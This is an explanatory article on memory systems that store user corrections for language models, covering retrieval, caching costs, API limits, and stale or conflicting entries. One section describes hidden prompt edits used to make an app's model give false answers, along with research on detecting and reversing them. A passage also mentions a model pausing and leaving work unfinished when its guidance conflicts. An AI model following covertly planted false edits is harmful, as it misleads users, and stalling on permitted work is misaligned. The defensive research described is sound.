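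The gains would probably be smaller in ordinary use. The feedback in the experiment was always correct, and few customers could list every action an agent should have taken. Each condition ran only once, so the confidence intervals don't cover variation between runs. Tablan and colleagues have a commercial interest in the result, but they released their data and test program, so others can check it.

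### Lessons without a user

Some systems use no outside feedback. In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads the record of an agent's attempt and judges whether it succeeded. The model then writes several lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and some advice. The lessons describe strategies to repeat after a success and mistakes to avoid after a failure. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) implements the method with the same model doing the task and judging the result, without access to the official score.

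Although the model writes the lessons, it doesn't choose which ones to read. ReasoningBank finds them by embedding similarity and adds them to the agent's instructions, much as MemPrompt adds a clarification. Ouyang and colleagues tested it with models from 2025 on WebArena, which has tasks on simulated websites, and SWE-Bench-Verified, which has real software problems:

| Benchmark | Model | No memory | ReasoningBank |
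|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| WebArena | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| WebArena | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% |
| SWE-Bench-Verified | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 38.8% |
| SWE-Bench-Verified | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 57.4% |

On WebArena's shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 39.0% without a memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures. With the lessons from failures added, the model solved about six more tasks, so the evidence that they help is weak.

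The judge was right only 72.7% of the time on these tasks. When Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%, the agent's success rate hardly changed, possibly because a lesson can be useful even if the verdict behind it is wrong. For example, an agent that fails to find an order may still have learned where the order history is.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE) keeps a standing set of instructions, or "playbook", instead of retrieving a few lessons for each task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use one model in three roles. The Generator attempts a task, the Reflector works out what went right or wrong, and the Curator turns the lessons into short entries. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often the Generator marked it helpful or harmful. Ordinary code, not a language model, adds the new entries to the playbook and removes near-duplicates.

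ACE works this way because letting a model rewrite all its instructions at every step can destroy them. With an earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, a single rewrite cut the notes from 18,282 tokens to 122. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much ACE depends on having the correct answers, using DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model from 2025. "Offline" below means that ACE built the playbook from training tasks before the test, and "online" means that it updated the playbook after each test question:

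| Test | No playbook | ACE with correct answers | ACE without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, offline | 42.4 | 59.4 | 57.2 |
| FiNER, offline | 70.7 | 78.3 | 71.1 |
| FiNER, online | 70.7 | 76.7 | 67.3 |
| Formula, offline | 67.5 | 85.5 | 83.0 |
| Formula, online | 67.5 | 76.5 | 78.5 |

In AppWorld, an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email. Failing code often produces an error message, which gives the agent useful feedback without revealing the answer. In FiNER, the model chooses among 139 labels for items in financial documents, and nothing signals a wrong choice. When correct answers weren't provided, the model did worse on FiNER with the online playbook than with no playbook. The results on Formula, a set of financial calculations, show that correct answers aren't always necessary.

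A long playbook costs less than its length suggests because a provider can reuse its processing of text that stays the same between prompts. In a test with GPT-5.1, this reuse covered 91.8% of input tokens and cut input costs by 82.6%.

*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) goes further by having an agent revise the procedure for building the instructions. It reports instructions of 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task. When a stronger model wrote the instructions and a weaker one used them, they lost 4 to 7% less performance than those of earlier methods.

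### What a user knows that the model doesn't

A model's lessons about itself are least reliable where MemPrompt's clarifications help most, which is when the model has misunderstood the question. When asked for a word similar to "good", GPT-3 answered "wood" because it interpreted the question as a request for a rhyme. If it had evaluated that answer itself, it would have recorded a success and made the same mistake next time, with a stored lesson supporting the wrong interpretation, because only the user could reveal that they wanted a synonym.

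An agent can collect more lessons on its own than from users, because it can draw one from every task, while users comment on only some errors and explain even fewer. Users can also be wrong about facts, and a program's error message may be better evidence of what went wrong than a user's theory. A sensible system would rely on users for what they meant and what they prefer, and on tests or error messages for whether a procedure works.

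This is easier if the memory records where each lesson came from. Tablan and colleagues' agent begins the titles of some rules with "VERIFIED RULE" and others with "AVOID", and it must not weaken a verified rule because of a later experience. But "VERIFIED RULE" covers two kinds of evidence. A rule written after a correction contains the known solution, while one written after a success contains the action that the agent thinks was decisive, and the agent could be wrong. A more precise label would also show whether the rule came from a user, a test or the model's own judgement.

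### Corrections in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

The major assistants now combine explicit notes with information they pick up from past chats. OpenAI introduced saved memories in ChatGPT in April 2024. ChatGPT saved these in response to strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember something. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that draws on many conversations. In June 2026, it began replacing the older system with a more capable version, described in OpenAI's *Dreaming*. The new version can also revise a memory as time passes, for example by changing a planned trip into a past one.

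Users can correct ChatGPT in conversation or by editing a summary of what it remembers. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, this summary may not include everything that can influence an answer. A "Sources" list below a response may identify the past chat, saved memory or file that ChatGPT used, but this list may also be incomplete. Users therefore can't always trace an unexpected answer to an entry, whereas a developer could with MemPrompt's table.

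The type of memory also affects how long a correction lasts. ChatGPT keeps a saved memory until the user deletes it, but what it learns from past chats can change as it updates what it treats as useful. OpenAI therefore recommends saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always remember.

Claude now saves memories as separate topics during a conversation, a change Anthropic announced on 25 August 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic updates Claude's memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics*, 2026). Users can read, edit or delete each topic, and an edit applies to every later conversation. Claude can also search past chats, and these searches appear in the conversation as tool calls. By default it doesn't save sensitive information, such as health or religion, so a correction about a medical condition might not last beyond the chat unless the user changes this setting.

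Gemini lets users save standing instructions, and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives "Always give me vegetarian recipes" as an example. Subscribers in the United States can also let Gemini draw on other Google services, including Gmail and Photos.

Deleting information is more complicated than deleting a row from a table, because several copies may exist:

| Assistant | How a user changes a memory | What can remain after the user deletes the chat |
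|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | edits the summary or a saved memory, or says what is wrong | a separate saved memory, or the same information in files and connected apps |
| Claude | edits or deletes a topic, or says what to change | topics that Claude saved from the chat |
| Gemini | edits or deletes saved information in the settings | the same information in a connected app |

ChatGPT is less likely to bring something up after a user selects "Don't mention this again", but the original source stays in place. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. To remove something Gemini learned from a connected app, users must delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app.

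Claude's older memory system summarised past chats every 24 hours, and deleting a chat removed it from the summary. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, topics now remain in memory after the user deletes the chat they came from. Users can therefore clear old chats without losing useful corrections, but to withdraw a correction they have to delete the topic as well.

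Users can also move memories between Claude and other assistants. Anthropic describes the feature as experimental and warns that Claude may not keep imported personal details that are unrelated to work. A memory may therefore change during import, unlike the frozen memories in Tablan and colleagues' experiment.

OpenAI has published some figures on how well ChatGPT uses what it remembers. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the results for the 2025 and 2026 systems:

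| OpenAI's measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| recalling facts about the user | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| following preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| staying accurate over time | 52.2% | 75.1% |

OpenAI ran these tests on its own product. They show a large improvement, but ChatGPT still failed to follow preferences in more than a quarter of cases. None of the three measures isolates corrections. In a test that did, a user would correct an error, start a new chat and make a similar request, and the tester would check whether ChatGPT repeated the error. The test would also include requests that the correction shouldn't affect.

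## What does access only through an API rule out?

Most companies that use a commercial language model don't have a copy of it. The model runs on the provider's servers, and customers' programs send requests and receive replies through an application programming interface (API). This is enough for a correction memory such as MemPrompt's, which only has to send and read text. Many other editing methods need more access, including some that researchers describe as suitable for black-box models.

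| What the developer can reach | What it makes possible | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| text in and text out | adding corrections or examples to the prompt, or sending some questions to another model | MemPrompt, IKE, MeLLo, SERAC |
| probabilities of output tokens | measuring how strongly the model prefers the new answer | CounterFact's usual scores |
| fine-tuning run by the provider | changing the weights by uploading training examples | a private version of a commercial model |
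| input embeddings | prompts made of trained vectors instead of words | persuasion tokens |
| activations, gradients and weights | replacing hidden states or rewriting chosen weights | GRACE, ROME, MEMIT, EngramEdit |

Fine-tuning by the provider changes the weights without showing them to the customer. The customer can use it to alter how a model answers a whole class of questions, but can't run a method such as ROME, which has to calculate a change to one particular layer.

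### Prompts made of vectors

A model converts each token in a prompt into a vector called an embedding. Since the vocabulary is fixed, text can produce only a fixed set of these vectors. Continuous prompts use vectors outside that set, so they don't work through a text API. Researchers find these vectors with gradients, which show how the model's output would change if each number in a vector changed slightly, and they keep the model's weights frozen.

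Youssef, Seifert and Schlötterer (2026), in *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs*, used trained vectors to replace IKE's 32 worked examples. They put up to ten vectors before the new fact and ten after it. Training minimised

KL(P_PT ‖ P_IKE)

where P_PT is the model's distribution over possible answers with the short prompt, P_IKE is its distribution with the full IKE prompt, and KL measures how far apart the two are. For neighbouring questions, the target was the unedited model's distribution instead.

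On CounterFact with Qwen2.5-7B, the model still favoured the original answer on 84.0% of neighbouring questions, compared with 73.8% with IKE and 85.5% before any edit. The prompt shrank from 959 tokens to 58, and the time per edit fell from 0.17 to 0.03 seconds. But training took almost 15.5 hours, so the method saves computing time only after about 398,000 requests.

Lin's *Prompt-based model editing* describes an earlier design that kept SERAC's memory and classifier but replaced its counterfactual model. A small network turned the retrieved edit and the question into a continuous prompt, which the frozen base model used to answer. Edit success on the QA-hard questions was 84%, compared with 28% when the base model received the same edit as text. The network also beat plain text with a larger T5 model it had not been trained with, but not with a smaller one. A developer could therefore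 reuse the network without retraining it, but would still need a way to feed vectors into the new model.

Continuous prompts also make stored corrections unreadable. On the fact-checking task, Lin looked up the real tokens closest to the vectors and found that almost all of them were unused placeholders. Lin concluded that the small network was classifying the claims itself and passing the result to the base model in a form people can't read.

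### Which methods need only text?

A method can need one kind of access for training, another for use, and a third for the scores in its paper:

| Method | Access to the model for training | Access for use | Access for its main scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemPrompt, standard retriever | none | text | text |
| SERAC | none | text | text, on question answering |
| IKE | none | text | token probabilities |
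| DR-IKE | text | text | text, with token probabilities for two extra measures |
| MO-IKE | text | text | token probabilities |
| Lin's network | gradients | input embeddings | text |
| persuasion tokens | gradients | input embeddings | token probabilities |

DR-IKE works with API-only access because its reward depends only on the model's answers, and the gradients flow through the retriever, not the language model. But training takes many requests. Five passes over the 300 training edits would take 4,500 requests, with three examples per edit and one request for each added example.

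*Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* also reports testing Gemini 2.0 Flash through its API for edit success, paraphrases and retention. The test omits the two measures that need log-probabilities (the logarithms of token probabilities). In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer reported requesting log-probabilities from the same model and receiving an error that the model did not support them. The paper's description of the Gemini test doesn't specify whether the retriever trained on Gemini's answers or an open model's.

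MO-IKE's reward also requires only the model's answers. Wang and colleagues build eight prompts for each edit. With three questions per prompt, three passes over 300 edits would take 21,600 requests if each question is sent separately. Computing their published scores requires more access, because the scores compare the probabilities of the old and new answers. If an API returns only the ten most probable tokens and just one of the two answers is among them, a developer can tell which answer is more probable but not by how much.

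A retriever trained on an open model can be used with a closed one because it only produces a text prompt, but how well it would work is less certain. Wang and colleagues successfully transferred a retriever between two small open models, but they tested no closed ones. A retriever trained on a small model may learn to prevent errors that a stronger model doesn't make.

If the API returns only text, developers can evaluate such a retriever by repeating each question and counting how often the model gives the new answer. If the model gives it with probability p, the standard error after n independent attempts is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 3 percentage points for p = 0.9 and n = 100. That is precise enough to compare two prompts that differ greatly, but it takes 100 requests per question, where one set of token probabilities might have been enough.

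### What OpenAI still offers

OpenAI has been withdrawing access to token probabilities from its strongest models. OpenAI's *Changelog* states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, doesn't support log-probabilities or custom temperatures. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must drop requests for log-probabilities unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. Developers can therefore measure token probabilities only when a model answers without reasoning, and the results may not apply when the same model reasons first.

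The restriction is older than GPT-6. A forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message from the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

OpenAI is also phasing out fine-tuning. It closed fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026, and in July to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can't start new training after 6 January 2027, but they can keep using the models they have trained until OpenAI retires the base models.

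OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 14 January 2027, along with every fine-tuned version of them. In a discussion called *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer wrote that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, was available only for the GPT-4.1 family. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 in early December 2026 can use the result for about six weeks.

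### One correction or the whole memory?

MemPrompt's retriever saved money in 2022 because GPT-3's price depended on prompt length, and a prompt that grew as corrections accumulated cost about three times as much. Prompt caching has since changed the comparison. When two requests begin with exactly the same text, the provider can reuse its processing of that text and charge less for it.

The example below uses OpenAI's standard prices for GPT-6.1 Sol, per million tokens: $2 for ordinary input, $2.50 for writing input to the cache and $0.10 for reading it back. Suppose that:

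- the memory holds 1,000 corrections of 40 tokens each
- the fixed instructions and examples take 400 tokens
- each new request takes 60 tokens
- 1,000 requests arrive close enough together for the cache to survive between them

A prompt with one retrieved correction has 400 + 40 + 60 = 500 tokens, and a prompt with the whole memory has 40,460. The table gives the input cost of 1,000 requests. It leaves out the retriever's running cost and the model's output, which should cost about the same in each case.

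| Prompt | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| one retrieved correction | $1.00 | too short to cache |
| one retrieved correction, with the fixed part extended to 1,024 tokens | $2.25 | $0.30 |
| the whole memory | $80.92 | $4.26 |

With caching, the whole memory costs about four times as much as the 500-token prompt, instead of 81 times. The middle row depends on a rule in OpenAI's caching guide that the cached part must be at least 1,024 tokens on GPT-5.6 and later models. Adding 624 tokens of useful examples brings the fixed part up to that minimum, so the longer prompt costs less than a third as much as the shorter one.

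Retrieval may not save money when the memory is small. Cached tokens cost 0.05 times the ordinary price on GPT-6.1 Sol. If the memory holds N corrections and is long enough to cache, each request that includes all of it costs as much as 0.05(400 + 40N) + 60 ordinary tokens, ignoring the initial write. This is cheaper than the short retrieved prompt of 500 tokens until N reaches 210, but cheaper than the extended prompt in the middle row only up to about 35 corrections.

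The savings depend on steady traffic. By default, OpenAI guarantees a cached prefix for only 30 minutes after its last use. If every request arrived after the cache had expired, each would write the whole memory to the cache again, and 1,000 requests would cost $101.12, more than without caching. Writing to a 12-hour cache costs 2.5 times the ordinary price, so on GPT-6.1 Sol it is cheaper than not caching by the third request.

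They also depend on the order of the prompt. Cached text has to match from the first token, so changing an early correction means paying to process everything after it again. New corrections should therefore go at the end of the memory, and a retrieved correction should go after all the fixed text. From GPT-6.2 onwards, the API appends a request's top-level instructions after the rest of the input, so a developer can put a retrieved correction there and change it with each request without invalidating the cache.

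Caches sometimes miss for other reasons. A customer testing GPT-5.6 reported in *Gpt-5.6 prompt caching fails on partial prefixes* (2026) that requests with a long shared beginning but a different final message never used the cache. Developers can now mark where the reusable part ends, and the API reports how many tokens it read from the cache. That number is worth checking before relying on the $4.26.

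Other providers have similar prices. IntuitionLabs reports that Anthropic charges 1.25 times its ordinary price to write a five-minute cache and 0.1 times that price to read it, and that Google discounts cached input by 90% on Gemini 2.5 and newer models. If reading the cache cost 0.1 times the ordinary price, the whole memory would cost nearly twice as much as in the table.

### Do long context windows make retrieval unnecessary?

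A memory of 1,000 corrections now fits easily in one prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input. This input limit leaves room for about 23,000 corrections of 40 tokens each, so few memories are too large to send whole.

Price is still an obstacle at that size. At OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* price of $10 per million input tokens, a full prompt costs at least $9.22. Even if almost all of it came from the cache at a tenth of the price, each question would cost about 92 cents.

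Sending every correction also puts unrelated ones in the prompt with each question. In the persuasion-token experiments, Youssef and colleagues put 100 other edits between the relevant one and the question. Llama 3 still preferred the new answer every time, but the share of neighbouring questions on which it preferred the original answer fell from 90% to 75%. GPT-J's share barely changed. The researchers had trained the persuasion tokens with only five or ten other edits at a time, so the drop may be a different size for corrections written as plain text.

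Putting the whole memory in the prompt ensures that no relevant correction is left out, and selecting only the relevant rules gave no advantage in TellOnce's test with 29 rules. A reasonable compromise is to keep the corrections that apply to most requests in a cached block and retrieve the rest. This still needs a retriever, but when it misses, only the narrower corrections are affected.

### What a stored correction can't enforce

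The model might not follow a correction in the prompt, and an API gives the developer no way to forbid the old answer. If a correction must always hold, such as a rule against refunds above a certain amount, the developer has to check the model's output with ordinary code before acting on it.

A stored correction can also conflict with text the developer didn't write. OpenAI's caching guide shows that OpenAI puts a hidden system message at the start of every prompt, before the developer's instructions and the conversation. OpenAI trains its models to put its own rules above a developer's, so no stored correction can reliably override a safety refusal.

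Stronger models can be better at following long instructions and still perform badly when the memory contradicts itself. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra is more sensitive than earlier models to guidance in files it can read, and that unclear or conflicting guidance may make it pause and leave work unfinished. OpenAI suggests stating in the prompt which instructions take priority. For a correction memory, this could mean adding a sentence on whether the user's current request overrides an older correction.

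A correction applies only to requests that pass through the memory system. If a company's support chatbot uses the memory but a colleague's spreadsheet tool calls the same API directly, the tool gets the uncorrected model. Editing the weights of a shared model would correct both.

The model behind the API can also change. OpenAI's "chat-latest" always points to a recent version used in ChatGPT, and its changelog lists three replacements under that name between June and October 2026. A developer whose corrections worked in September might find in October that some had become unnecessary or had started to cause new errors.

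Even an ordinary model name doesn't guarantee identical behaviour. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images, and it advised customers to rerun their evaluations. Any corrections users had stored for those image errors would have stayed in memory after the fix.

Retiring a model forces a larger change. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised versions and as little as two weeks for previews, with exceptions for safety and legal compliance. It listed only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 will shut down on 11 December 2026, after about 16 months.

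Unlike a fine-tuned model, a correction memory survives such a change, but its entries need testing. Before switching, a developer can send each stored request to the new model with and without its correction. The entry can probably be deleted if the answer is right without the correction, and it needs rewriting if the answer is wrong even with it. At the prices and lengths in the example above, testing 1,000 corrections would take 960,000 input tokens and cost $1.92, plus the cost of output.

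### Detecting and reversing a hidden edit

Users of an app built on a language model usually can't see what the app adds to their questions. A developer can therefore add a correction without users seeing it, and someone who wants the app to give false answers can add false information the same way. In *How to Make LLMs Forget*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested whether such edits leave traces in the model's output and whether adding something to the prompt can cancel them.

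For detection, they trained a simple classifier on the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens. Half the prompts contained an IKE edit and half contained only a question. With Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier detected 86% of the prompts that contained an edit, and 80% of the prompts it flagged did contain one. The results with GPT-J and GPT2-XL were similar.

These numbers would be worse in use, where hidden edits should be rare. Based on the published figures, the classifier wrongly flagged about 21% of the unedited prompts. If one request in 100 contained a hidden edit, only about 4% of the classifier's warnings would be correct.

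The comparison was also easier than the real problem. The edited prompts had a long series of examples before the question, and the unedited ones had nothing before it. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise the effect of any long, relevant context, and might also flag an honest app that adds a passage from an encyclopaedia. The method also needs token probabilities, so it wouldn't work with GPT-6 Astra or for users of most apps, who see only the reply.

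To reverse an edit, Youssef and colleagues put one or more extra tokens between the edit and the question. They first used trained vectors, chosen to minimise

KL(P_r ‖ P_o) + KL(P_n ‖ P_o)

Here P_o is the model's output distribution for the question alone. P_r is its distribution for the edit, the extra tokens and the question together, so the first term pushes the model back towards its original answer. P_n is its distribution for the extra tokens and the question with no edit, so the second term discourages side effects on ordinary prompts. They then looked for real tokens from the vocabulary that would do the same job. The table shows how often the model's next token matched its original one, using the best result for each approach:

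| Model | Edit left in place | Trained vectors | Real tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 1.9% | 82.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-J | 2.2% | 84.3% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.6% | 86.0% | 0.9% |

On the two older models, the special token that marks the start of a text by itself restored the original next token in 76% of cases with GPT2-XL and 61% with GPT-J. Youssef and colleagues suggest that it signals the beginning of a new context. It didn't help with Llama. Most attempts to find real tokens did much worse than the best ones, and the average was 38% for GPT2-XL and 43% for GPT-J.

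When reversal was applied to unedited prompts, the trained vectors changed about 9% to 16% of answers, and the real tokens changed roughly a quarter to a third. Using a detector first would reduce this damage, but only if it rarely flagged unedited prompts.

These results don't give users of a closed model a practical defence, because finding the extra tokens requires the model's gradients and using the trained vectors requires its input embeddings. The provider has both and could offer reversal as a service. A user who suspects an app can more simply ask the same model the same question outside the app and compare the answers, if the provider offers another way to reach the model.

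For a developer whose memory contains honest corrections, the experiments are the clearest evidence that a prompt doesn't erase anything from the model. In GPT-J, the original top answer was still among the ten most likely next tokens after more than 60% of the edits.

### When is provider fine-tuning the better choice?

Fine-tuning suits behaviour that should be the same in almost every request, such as a house style or a fixed output format. It needs no retriever, and it affects every program that calls the fine-tuned model, including programs that don't use a memory. It can also teach a model how to use corrections, as SERAC's training did for its counterfactual model, while the corrections stay in a memory.

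A correction memory is better than fine-tuning for facts that change, preferences that differ between users, and anything an administrator may need to withdraw. Deleting an entry takes effect at the next request, whereas removing the effect of one example from a fine-tuned model usually means training it again.

Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily save money by shortening the prompt. When OpenAI introduced prompt caching in 2024, a million input tokens cost $2.50 for GPT-4o and $3.75 for a fine-tuned version. If fine-tuning removes s tokens from a prompt of T tokens, the input becomes cheaper only when

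3.75(T − s) < 2.50T

which means that s has to be more than a third of T. Removing a single 40-token correction from a 500-token prompt would have raised the input cost by 38%. Output also cost 50% more, and the customer had to pay for training.

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, so a developer who starts now and wants to fine-tune has to use another provider or an open-weight model, whose weights are free to download. Running an open-weight model also gives the developer access to its token probabilities, embeddings and gradients, which makes every method in the first table possible. But the developer has to run the model, and the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones.

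## What goes wrong as the memory grows or its entries conflict?

Every correction in a memory is one more entry that the retriever can match by mistake. Suppose the gate wrongly accepts each irrelevant entry with probability p, and that these errors are independent. With N irrelevant entries in memory, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − p)^N

| Irrelevant entries, N | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 |
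|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

A gate that rejects 99.9% of irrelevant entries will let at least one through on most requests once the memory holds 1,000 of them. To keep that risk constant as the memory grows tenfold, a developer has to make the gate about ten times less likely to admit each irrelevant entry.

False matches are rarely independent in practice. If ten users have stored nearly the same correction, a request that matches one of their entries will probably match all ten. A memory of 1,000 entries in 50 groups of near-duplicates would behave more like a memory of 50, with about a 5% risk of a false match. In a system like MemPrompt, which uses only the best match, a false match does no harm if the right correction scores higher.

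The similarity of the entries seems to matter more than their number. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, stored invented drug measurements and retrieved the five closest to each question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every test question correctly, whether the store held 100 facts or 10,000. But when they searched 40 documents in ten groups of near-duplicates, the top result was the right document only 20% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from picking at random within the correct group.

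A larger memory can do less damage to unrelated requests. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* tested an editor that adds up to four retrieved edits to every prompt. As the memory grew from 1 edit to 16, accuracy on unrelated tasks fell, but it recovered as the memory grew further, while accuracy on the edited facts mostly kept falling. The paper attributes the recovery to a large memory being more likely to contain edits that resemble the prompt without disrupting the answer.

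Raising the similarity threshold reduces false matches but loses many correct ones. *TweakLLM* (2025) measured this for semantic caches, which reuse an old answer when a new question is similar enough. At a threshold of 0.70, about 10% of the reused answers didn't fit the new question. With a reranker and a threshold of 0.97, 3% didn't fit, but the cache found only about a fifth of the answers it could have reused. No threshold removes the problem entirely, because an invalid match can score as high as a valid one (*Similarity Is Not Validity*, 2026).

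Retrieving more entries and letting the model ignore the irrelevant ones may also help. *Memanto* (2026) raised its score on LongMemEval, a test of memory for long conversations, by 28.4 points when it retrieved 100 entries instead of 10. This works less well when the extra entries contradict the right one.

### When a correction goes out of date

A user who once wanted short answers may now want long ones, and both requests are equally similar to the next question. Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, measured this problem with 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020. A question about the cyclist Peter Sagan's current team, for example, matches his old team about as well as his new one. The results below come from the 468 facts that Murshed kept for testing:

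| Method | Top result is current | Top five contain both old and new versions |
|---|---|---|
| similarity alone | 46.4% | 97.4% |
| the newer of the two most similar entries | 92.5% | 97.4% |
| overwrite an old entry if the new one is similar enough | 85.9% | 13.7% |
| overwrite, with perfect knowledge of which entries describe the same fact | 97.9% | 0% |

Sorting by date leaves old versions in the results, although it appears to solve most of the problem. To measure the harm, Murshed compared two methods that always returned the same top result and differed only in whether they kept old versions. When the entries had no dates, keeping old versions lowered the two reader models' accuracy by 29.5 and 65.6 percentage points. A system that puts several corrections in the prompt should therefore remove outdated ones or at least show each correction's date.

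Overwriting an old entry with a new one works only if the system detects that both describe the same fact. When later entries used short forms of a name, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", the score for overwriting by similarity fell from 85.9% to 51.3%. A matcher with a list of possible short forms scored 77.6%. Clarifications are probably harder to match, because "I wanted a synonym" and "rhymes from now on, please" contain no name.

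A memory with outdated entries can be worse than no memory. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) simulated an agent that had to choose a working way to use its tools, then reversed which choices worked. After the reversal, the agent succeeded 30.9% of the time with no memory and 21.0% with a memory that kept everything. A last-write-wins rule, which replaces an entry when a newer one arrives, also scored 21.0%. The rule stored only successful actions in this test, so the old entry stayed in use until the agent happened to find something that worked. A correction memory could have the same problem when users say an answer is wrong but not what they want instead.

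TEPA, their own method, scored 95.0%. It counts how often later evidence supports an entry, s, and how often it conflicts, f, and estimates the entry's validity as

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA retires an entry if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This rule alone would be slow, since an entry with five successes would need 14 failures before q fell below 0.3. So TEPA also retires an entry if its recent success rate drops below 0.34, once there are at least three results.

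Zhou and colleagues also give a condition under which keeping every entry is worse than having no memory. If the system retrieves an outdated entry with probability ξ and the agent follows it with probability η, this happens when ξη is greater than the benefit of the entries that are still valid.

The 95% is close to a best case because fixed programs carried out the tasks instead of a language model, and TEPA received labels showing which entries were about the same thing. On a public benchmark that always includes the new fact, last-write-wins did as well as TEPA. Last-write-wins may therefore be enough when users say what should replace the old entry.

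Users often don't say that anything has changed. *STALE* (2026) tested models on 400 conflicts that they had to infer. For example, a user who mentions moving to another city probably has a new commute too. Models sometimes recognised that a memory was out of date but still failed to act on the new information. Changes that invalidated several memories at once were especially difficult. Memory systems may also delete too little. *MINTEval* (2026) found that the Mem-α system rarely deleted anything on any dataset it tested.

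### When both corrections are right

If two users mean different things by the same phrase, neither correction is out of date. A rule that favors the most recent correction would give both users whatever the last one asked for. Madaan and colleagues tested MemPrompt with one user at a time and warned that a shared memory would have to deal with incompatible entries.

Giving each user a separate memory prevents these conflicts, but every user then has to correct the same misreading. The earlier rough estimate was that one error in 22 produces a usable correction. At that rate, fifty users with a shared memory would see about 22 errors in total before the system learned a phrasing, compared with about 1,100 if their memories were separate.

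More recent systems share some entries and keep others private. ShareMem, described in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), lets agents learn procedures from other users' experience but takes preferences only from the current user's store. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) gives each entry one of four scopes: everyone, one user, one agent, or one user with one agent. If a user wants brief replies from a coding agent and detailed ones from a research agent, the system adds an entry for that user-agent pair and keeps the existing one.

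Even one person's memory can contain conflicts that no general rule will settle. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) describes preferences that depend on the situation, habits that people repeatedly drop and resume, and sources that disagree, such as a user's own account and an official record.

Stating when each rule applies helps if the right behavior depends on the situation. "WHEN writing to a client, THEN use formal English" can coexist with the opposite rule for friends. In TellOnce's tests, adding scope and automatic checks to the relevant rules raised compliance from 54.0% to 70.1%, but the experiment didn't separate their effects. Tablan and colleagues let their agent merge two verified rules when nearly identical situations require different actions, but don't report how much merging contributed. If the system doesn't know which condition applies, asking the user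 is safer than guessing from the dates of the corrections.

### What a model loses when it rewrites its memory

Merging entries saves space and removes contradictions, but it can also remove things that were still true. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, measured both effects with AgingBench, which runs memory systems through simulated histories of 50 sessions. The table shows five of the ten systems, using GPT-6 Luna:

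| System | What it keeps | Facts missing at the end | Accuracy lost on facts still stored, in points | Changed facts answered with another version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | the raw history | 0% | 37 | 54% |
| MemoryOS | extracted entries | 0% | 22 | 85% |
| SimpleMem | extracted entries | 0% | 11 | 9% |
| Self-managed | the model's own notes | 9% | 3 | 6% |
| Consolidating | a memory that it keeps rewriting | 97% | 17 | 4% |

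Consolidating kept up with changes best, but it lost almost everything else. MemoryOS lost nothing but usually gave an outdated answer. Naive RAG's 37-point loss directly measures crowding, because its facts never changed and all remained in the store. The model rarely answered "I don't know" and increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else.

A better model helped with self-managed notes but not with naive RAG. Naive RAG lost 37 points with both GPT-6 Luna and GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, because neither model could use a fact that the retriever hadn't found. With self-managed notes, 76% of the facts were missing at the end when GPT-4o-mini wrote them, compared with 9% for GPT-6 Luna.

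A newer model can keep fewer stored facts than the one it replaces. When Zhu and colleagues replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 with Haiku 5.5 at session 30, the share of stored facts that the Consolidating system still had at the end was 64 percentage points lower than without the switch. The share barely changed in systems that retrieve separate entries. A developer who lets a model rewrite the correction memory should therefore save a copy of the original entries before upgrading.

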